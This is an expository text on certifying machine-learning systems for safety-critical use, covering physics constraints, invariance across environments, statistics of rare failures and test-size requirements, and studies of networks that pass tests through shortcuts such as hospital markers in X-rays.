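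A formula can also cover combinations that nobody has tried. In 1997, a Swedish magazine found that the Mercedes A-class could flip over in a sudden swerve at a fairly low speed. For a car whose centre of mass is at height *h* and whose wheels are a distance *b* to either side of it, a simple balance of forces gives the speed at which it starts to tip in a curve of radius *r*:

v = √(g × r × b / h)

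where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A real car is more complicated, as Agrell and colleagues acknowledge, but they think that engineers could have checked this before building one. The formula covers every speed and every curve, in the same way that the comparison in the door controller covers every speed of the train.

They recommend building such knowledge into the learned model. The model should be flexible enough to fit complex behaviour, accept constraints from physics, and output a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. A constraint may set an upper bound on the output, or require it never to increase as some input rises. For instance, the strength of a corroding pipe cannot increase as the corrosion gets deeper. A model with that constraint cannot predict that the pipe regains strength at depths for which it has no data. DNV's *Probabilistic machine learning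 for safety-critical applications*, a later description of this work, describes using engineering knowledge to identify which variables affect which others, and data to estimate by how much.

Agrell (2019), in *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints*, turned the idea into a working method. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to the possible curves through the data, so its uncertainty grows where data are sparse. Agrell's method chooses a finite set of extra points and keeps only curves that satisfy the constraint at all of them. With enough well-placed points, the constraint holds everywhere with high probability, but not with certainty, because a curve may still violate it between two points.

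The remedy depends on having the physical knowledge, and Agrell and colleagues limit their argument to problems for which it is available at least in principle. No equation describes what a pedestrian looks like. Physics can still rule out some errors in a camera system, since a person can't move 30 metres between two frames, but it can't make the network ignore crossings. Agrell and colleagues also accept that data alone may be enough when there are extensive records of both operation and failure and the system stays well within them. AI in high-hazard industries mostly lacks such records. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, warns in *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* that much of the experience and historical data behind established technologies does not exist for AI, and that risk assessments must reflect the uncertainty.

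### Comparing several environments

Without an equation, researchers can still look for stable links by comparing data from several *environments*, such as different cities or hospitals. If crossings agree with the label in 98% of images from one city and 70% from another, the link is evidently unstable. Pooling the images would hide this difference.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in pictures. The background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand, in 95% of pictures from one environment and 70% from another. The animal's shape has the same relationship with the label in both, so a method that keeps only stable relationships will keep the shape and drop the background. With unlimited data, such methods can identify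 the right features if every set of features that includes a shortcut, such as the background, gives different best predictions in at least two of the environments. If the background matched the animal in 95% of pictures in every environment, comparing environments would not show that the background is a shortcut.

Dropping the shortcut is the best choice for an environment where the background always misleads, but it also throws away useful information wherever the background matches more than half the time. This may partly explain why causal methods did so poorly in Nastl and Hardt's comparison. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) add in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the available environments usually do not differ enough to identify the stable features.

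The search is hard for computers as well. Finding the linear formula that best fits a set of data is quick, but Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial stable linear formula is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. With 30 candidate features, there are more than a billion subsets to consider. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and their own method is efficient when the variables have a simple enough structure.

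Some recent work aims lower, at predictions that stay good without any claim about causes. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, need only two environments and very weak assumptions about the data. For a linear predictor with weights β, they prove that the largest average squared error over a whole class of unseen environments is exactly

½ R₊(β) + ½ γ R_Δ⁺(β)

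R₊ is the sum of the errors in the two known environments. R_Δ⁺ penalises relying on relationships that changed between them, and γ sets how far a new environment may depart from the known ones in the same directions. At γ = 0, minimising this expression amounts to ordinary fitting on the pooled data. Raising γ lowers accuracy somewhat on the known data but protects against larger changes.

A guarantee like this is much closer to what a safety engineer wants than a single test score, but it covers only the kinds of change seen between the two environments. If two cities differ only in how many people are on the streets, and people and crossings appear without each other equally rarely in both, the guarantee does not cover a third city where they often appear separately, whatever the value of γ. Berarducci and colleagues also distinguish robustness from causality. Interpreting the weights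 as causal requires further conditions, including that the average outcome, given its causes, is the same in every environment.

That condition can fail in practice. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) considers networks that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals. If the hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, the same X-ray will rightly get different labels, and the relationship these methods look for does not exist. According to *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026), the methods also typically need labelled outcomes from every environment. These may be hard to get for a place where the system has not yet operated.

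A small number of labelled examples from the new place can help, within limits that Kostin and colleagues worked out for linear models. In their example, doctors predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A model based only on causes of the disease will carry over but ignores every symptom, so a model that also uses a symptom may be better if that symptom looks the same in both populations. To choose between such models, the doctors need a number of new cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the models. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably pick the better one. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

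*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs close to the optimum under a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This supports the view that dependable behaviour under change is linked to causal knowledge. The theorem doesn't give a certifier an easier test, because it applies only to agents that already perform well under all those shifts, which is what the certifier has to establish in the first place.

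## How much a test can show: the statistics of rare failures

Suppose a team has dealt with shortcuts and changing conditions, and has drawn its test images at random from the same source as the images the system sees in service. The test set is still finite, so it can miss a failure that is rare enough, and simple arithmetic shows how rare that is.

### What a test without failures supports

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the network fails on one image. If the images are independent of each other, the chance that it gets all of *n* images right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 images, that chance is about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 images can therefore state with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 1 image in 1,000. For other sizes of test, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

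p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) explains that the 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread the 95% as the probability that the network is good enough.

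The test will also often reject good networks. A network that fails on exactly 1 image in 1,000 has only a one in twenty chance of passing a test of 3,000 images without a failure. To have a nineteen in twenty chance, it would have to fail on only about 1 image in 58,000.

Most networks fail on some test images, and their developers want to know how far the measured error rate may be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any error rate:

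P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

For a margin ε of one percentage point and a 5% chance of being wrong, *n* is ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 images. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images. The inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare. After 18,400 images without a failure, it guarantees only an error rate below 1%, while the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,100.

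### From images to flight hours

The same rule applies to hours of operation. For the tolerable rates that the FAA attaches to failure conditions, it gives these figures:

| Failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One aircraft flying non-stop | 100 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
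| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Real test sets for neural networks are far smaller. One study of a runway-alignment system used 26,396 images. Even with no failures, a test of that size would bound the failure rate only at about 1.1 in 10,000 images. At one image a second, that allows 0.4 failing images an hour, about 400 million times the catastrophic rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one failing image does not crash an aircraft. Relating them requires a further argument, and the lane-keeping example showed how much such an argument depends on whether errors come in runs.

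Failures usually occur together in neighbouring frames, because those frames look alike. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. The images are therefore not independent, and the 3/n rule overstates what the test supports.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Its final test set has 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights. No landing sequence contributed images to both the training set and the test set, so the network was not tested on near-copies of its training data. This separation does not make the test images independent of each other. If the images were independent, a test without failures would bound the failure rate at about 1 image in 1,200. If all frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the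 test amounts to nine trials, and nine successes only show that the detector fails on fewer than 28% of flights.

The effective number of independent images is normally somewhere between the number of landings and the total number of images. A common approximation is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per landing and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 images per landing and a correlation of 0.5, the 26,396 images would count as about 520 independent ones, and the bound would weaken from 0.011% to about 0.6%.

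### Testing for longer, or faster

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait 1,141,550 years. With ten copies they would expect to wait 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

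Running the tests faster than real time helps in some cases. The expected test time is

R × K × t / P

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* the number of inputs per unit of time in use, *t* the length of the mission and *P* the allowed probability of failure. A system that receives one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

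Butler and Finelli assumed expensive hardware, of which testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. A frozen neural network can run in any number of simulators at once, and its answers can be checked against the runway position stored in each simulator. A million simulators running in real time would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Computing power may therefore remove the obstacle Butler and Finelli described in 1993, but the tests would measure the failure rate in simulated flights. That rate applies to real flights only if the simulator leaves out nothing that would cause failures more often than the claimed rate, and more hours in the simulator cannot establish that.

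Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten the wait enough either. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which testers removed faults from a program one by one, and its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 faults, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

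*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a program or retraining a neural network can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that fault may do.

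Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software, but they still thought software should have numerical targets. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation sets levels of rigour for software instead of failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

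In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how safe they are, and Zhao and colleagues give their main figures. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than those drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars are 20% better than people would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years for the same fleet. Over that distance, the better cars would have about 43 fatal events, compared with about 54 for cars only as good as people. With fewer miles, chance could easily explain the difference.

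### Giving credit for what engineers already know

All these calculations ignore what was known about the system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The test results then update the prior. But with few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can seldom justify a complete one.

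*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks them for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is already at or below an engineering goal ε, and a limit below which no real car could go. Many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. If the claim is that the rate is below *p*, and *n* miles have passed without a fatal event, these are the goal ε itself and a rate just above *p*. The resulting confidence is

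θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for the number of miles gives approximately

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* equal to the human rate and ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles without a fatal event, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The method reduces the miles needed only if the prior confidence is above about one half. At 95% it requires no driving, because the assessor already has the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

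The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety channel without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify conventionally. The statistics then rest partly on traceable software. High prior confidence in the network itself is much harder to justify. Rushby could argue that rigorous development makes conventional software more likely to have no dangerous faults at all. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that this argument works for learned models, because failures in them are too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues accept that justifying strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars remains an unsolved problem.

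The method also cannot support a claim of a rate below ε, however many miles are driven without a fatal event, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. If people die during testing, the method requires a very large amount of driving. With 43 fatal events, supporting a claim of 20% better than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

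*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the approach to tests that may depend on each other, as video frames do. It added a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed directly by another.

### Looking where failures are likely

A tester can also learn more from each test by choosing the tests well. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is in fog, and a runway detector fails on one foggy approach in ten and never otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a tester who samples approaches at random would need about 500,000 to see 50 failures.

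*Importance sampling* produces the same estimate from 1,000 approaches. The tester makes half of them foggy and sees about 50 failures. Fog is 500 times as common in the test as in real life, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the tester weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how likely conditions *x* are to occur in use and q(x) is how likely the tester was to choose them.

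The method needs a correct p(x). If fog actually affects one approach in 100, the true failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and the test results would not reveal the mistake. The tester must also know to sample fog.

*Bayesian safety validation* searches for the troublesome conditions automatically. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tried it on a neural network that detects runways, with images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It works like this:

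1. The engineers describe each test by a few numbers. Here there were two, the angle of the approach (1° to 7°) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles).
2. They state how likely each combination is in use. The angle followed a bell curve around 3°, and short distances were more likely than long ones.
3. A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Agrell combined with physical constraints, predicts the chance of failure for every combination from the tests so far.
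4. The algorithm picks three new tests. One is where the prediction is most uncertain, one is on the predicted border between success and failure, and one is a random draw from the region where it predicts failure. At first it favours conditions that are likely in use, and later it spreads out.
5. The simulator produces the three images, the network processes them, and the Gaussian process takes in the results. Then the algorithm returns to step 4.
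6. At the end, the algorithm goes through a grid of 250,000 combinations and adds up the likelihood of those where it predicts failure.

After 333 rounds, or 999 images, the team had found 571 failures, compared with the six or so that ordinary sampling would have found. The estimated probability of failure was 0.0058, about 1 in 170, and had settled after just over 400 images. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the right value.

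This is a very efficient way to find weaknesses, and the developers can use the failures to improve the network. It is weaker as evidence for a failure rate, because the final figure comes from the Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby conditions give similar results and so may miss a small region of failures between the tested points. In one artificial problem with two separate failure regions, a version that only refined known borders was wrong by 94% after 90 tests, while the full method was wrong by about 4%. The runway estimate also has no confidence bound, and it covers only two variables, leaving out others such as weather, time of day and the choice of airport. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends largely on the assumed likelihoods, and suggest learning these from flight data.

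Durand and colleagues used the method in a complete argument for certification. Their notional hazard analysis allowed a missed runway in 1 approach in 10,000. They stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds, and again estimated the probability of a miss at 0.0058, which is 58 times the limit. The repeated figure is odd, since they had assumed different likelihoods before. One of their remedies is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the requirement.

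Narrowing the operating domain is a legitimate way to meet a requirement, as long as something else guides the aircraft until it enters that domain. But the argument compares a requirement per approach with an estimate for a single image at a random point of an approach, which contains many images. If each image had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, at least one of 100 images would fail on about 1% of approaches. Whether that matters depends on how well the tracker compensates for failed images.

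### Generalisation bounds

Another approach, from statistical learning theory, is to predict performance on new data from performance on the training data. A *generalisation bound* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates on the training data and on new data differ by at most ε. If the bound were tight, a developer would hardly need a test set.

The classic bound depends on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples for which models of a given kind can reproduce every possible labelling. In the form that the European aviation regulator EASA gives in its concept paper on machine learning, the gap is less than

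√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of training examples. For a simple linear rule with ten inputs, *d* is 11. With 100,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 3.3 percentage points. For a network with a VC dimension of 10 million, even 100 million training images only limit it to 55 points. If the network made no mistakes in training, the bound would still allow it to be wrong more often than a coin toss. A margin of one percentage point would take over a trillion images.

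The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model of that kind and every possible source of data, including one with random labels that a large network could memorise. Real networks often do much better than the bound guarantees. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that most of the older bounds do not explain why deep networks work well in practice, and that researchers are again looking for tighter ones for particular data or network structures. Even a tight bound of this type would assume that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the data in use.

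EASA nevertheless asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and to verify them later on the test set. It concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it expects that sharper ones may become available. In the meantime, it accepts bounds that come from the test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound, so in practice applicants still need a large test set.

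That test set has to stay unused until the end. If a team tries 100 finished networks on the same images and picks the best, it needs about 41,500 images instead of 18,400 for the margin of one percentage point. If it looks at the failures and retrains, neither number applies. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one.

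### Which conditions, which version, which failures

All of these methods produce a failure rate for particular conditions. Bensalem and colleagues write the error rate of a network as a sum over all possible inputs, with each wrong answer weighted by how often that input occurs in use. This weighting makes the error rate the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so a test score is meaningful to a safety engineer, but other weights would give a different number. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

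The rate also applies to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to be run on the version the claim covers. This is a burden for developers who update their cars every few weeks. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of test reports from Waymo, the self-driving car company, which recorded 528 takeovers by human drivers. Their best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest change may have broken the trend and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

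Finally, a test counts only what its designers have defined as a failure, so unintended behaviour that they did not think to include does not raise the measured failure rate, however often it occurs in the test. Moss and colleagues counted missed runways, so their estimate would not have included cases where the network mistook a road for a runway. Delseny and colleagues similarly note that the usual measures for pedestrian detection count a missed pedestrian and a false detection as the same error, although the first may kill someone and the second causes needless hard braking.

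### Requirements that a test can meet

Many requirements are much less strict than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Zhao and colleagues mention robots that inspect offshore rigs, for which a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 miles might be enough. Supporting that claim takes about 3,000 miles without a failure, or about 830 if the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 miles. A standby system that acts only when something else goes wrong can have a requirement per demand instead of per hour, and testers can stage thousands of realistic demands.

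The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is a borderline case. Its requirement of at most 1 missed runway in 10,000 approaches calls for about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. The cargo airline involved in the project made more than 400 flights a week with ordinary aircraft. If every flight had carried the detector, disconnected from the controls, the airline could have collected the evidence in about a year and a half. The network would have had to stay frozen throughout, and a single miss would have lengthened the test by more than half.

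Such a test is practical because the detector is a small part of a larger system in which other equipment checks its output, so the detector's own requirement can be modest. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. He therefore expects that standards will not require quantification, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

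## Experiments on models that pass their tests for the wrong reasons

The network that braked for crossings instead of people was an invented example. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks with equal scores also follow different rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained the same networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks are now outdated, but the design isolates the question well because the copies share their data, program and ordinary test.

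### One training recipe, many different networks

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another large collection, and trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, on each of two tasks. Every copy took the usual held-out test and then a *stress test*, which checks one kind of behaviour that the held-out test does not cover.

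| Task | Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | 19.7% correct on pixelated images (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| Recognise objects (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% correct (0.1) | 55.5% correct on pixelated images (0.8) |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
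| Rate how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |

Most of the fall from 76% to 20% is common to all 50 copies of ResNet-50, and shows only that pixelated images are hard for them. The evidence of underspecification is the spread between the copies. Given these standard deviations, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be half a point apart on the ordinary test and about 11 points apart on the pixelated images. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

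Even on the ordinary test, models with equal scores answered differently. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs on average. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, their answers differed for 51% of the photographs.

The language stress test measured how much a model relied on stereotypes about jobs, for instance by treating "a doctor" as more similar to "a man" than to "a woman". If a model didn't use these stereotypes, its similarity scores would not correlate with employment statistics. Some copies relied on the stereotypes much more than others, but the more accurate copies relied on them about as much as the rest. So the models didn't have to learn the stereotypes to do the task, and those that did scored about as well on the ordinary test.

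D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the specific trained weights that were tested, not to the network design or training method, so a retrained model needs new stress tests even if only the random seed has changed.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of this problem in medicine. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

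A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower on each of the two sources separately, with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, so combining them in one test evidently raised its score. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

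Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

This established that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The team therefore changed the strength of the clue. It put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall but divided differently between the hospitals. Then it trained a network on each group:

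| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five networks rank in opposite order on the two tests, so a developer who chose the one with the best held-out score would have chosen the worst one for Indiana. The exact ranking may be partly due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. But the gap between the two tests was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups, while the balanced group had almost no gap.

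The problem remains even when a network is used only in the hospital that trained it. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The team discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

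### Swapping the marker on a COVID-19 X-ray

During the pandemic, researchers published many networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high scores. In several of the training datasets, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way to see what they relied on. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the team had to rebuild the networks because researchers usually shared instructions rather than trained models.

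The rebuilt network had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from its own sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the other collection. Simpler networks did no better. Limiting the Spanish positives to patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease to a radiologist did not help either.

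To identify the shortcuts, the team made *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the edges of the image and the *laterality markers*, the letters or tokens that show the left or right side of the body. The team then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the edges of the image.

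Finally, the team manually swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about four of 1,000 random patch swaps of the same size had a larger effect. The positive patient's estimate fell, but only to about 99%, so the marker was one of several features that the network used.

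An external test can also miss shortcuts. In both collections, the patients' shoulders were typically higher in the positive images than in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders up in a negative image raised the network's estimate, so this medically irrelevant cue may have improved the external score of 0.76 too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of the disease.

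A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the correct label in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Performance can still drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network on two sets of COVID-19 X-rays from one institution with overlapping dates. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set used to develop it and 0.67 on the other.

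### Why asthma looked protective

In the X-ray studies, testing at another hospital at least showed that something was wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model from the 1990s that would probably have passed even that test. Researchers in a large American project wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features.

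Another model in the project learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

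No held-out test could have exposed this, because the patients with asthma in the test data had received intensive care too. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set if it predicts that asthma lowers risk. He considers such a model good for a health insurer, which only needs to predict outcomes under existing care, but not for decisions about treatment. Data from another hospital would have confirmed the rule if the doctors there gave asthma patients the same care.

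The team found the rule because people could read it, much as a reviewer can find the depot lines in the door controller. They assumed, without demonstrating it, that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by training it without that feature, but they decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care.

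Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients, with a model that is easier to inspect. It adds up separate contributions:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, delete or redraw. The model again gave asthma a lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had similar explanations. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy in this comparison, but it had only 46 features, each with a meaning that doctors understood, unlike the pixels in a camera image.

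### Larger models and more varied data

Developers now often start from models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. D'Amour and colleagues' results already suggested that this helps. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data, got 55.5% of the pixelated images right, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. But the copies of BiT still differed more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test.

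*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 public vision-language models, which learn from images with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions. In one test, UrbanCars, the models classify cars as city types, such as compacts, or country types, such as pickups. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, along with a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. A model that relies on the scenery will do badly on a pickup in a city street next to a traffic light.

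Model size had no consistent effect on scores for the worst group in UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and scored higher in all but one comparison. On the worst group in UrbanCars, it averaged 4.2 points lower, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

Training data made more of a difference. Models trained on more images or on filtered images tended to do better on UrbanCars. Among models trained on roughly two billion images, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.7% for one carefully filtered collection and 54.1% for an unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models behind the two averages may also differ in design. Comparisons that varied only the training data pointed in the same direction but gave no single figure for the gain.

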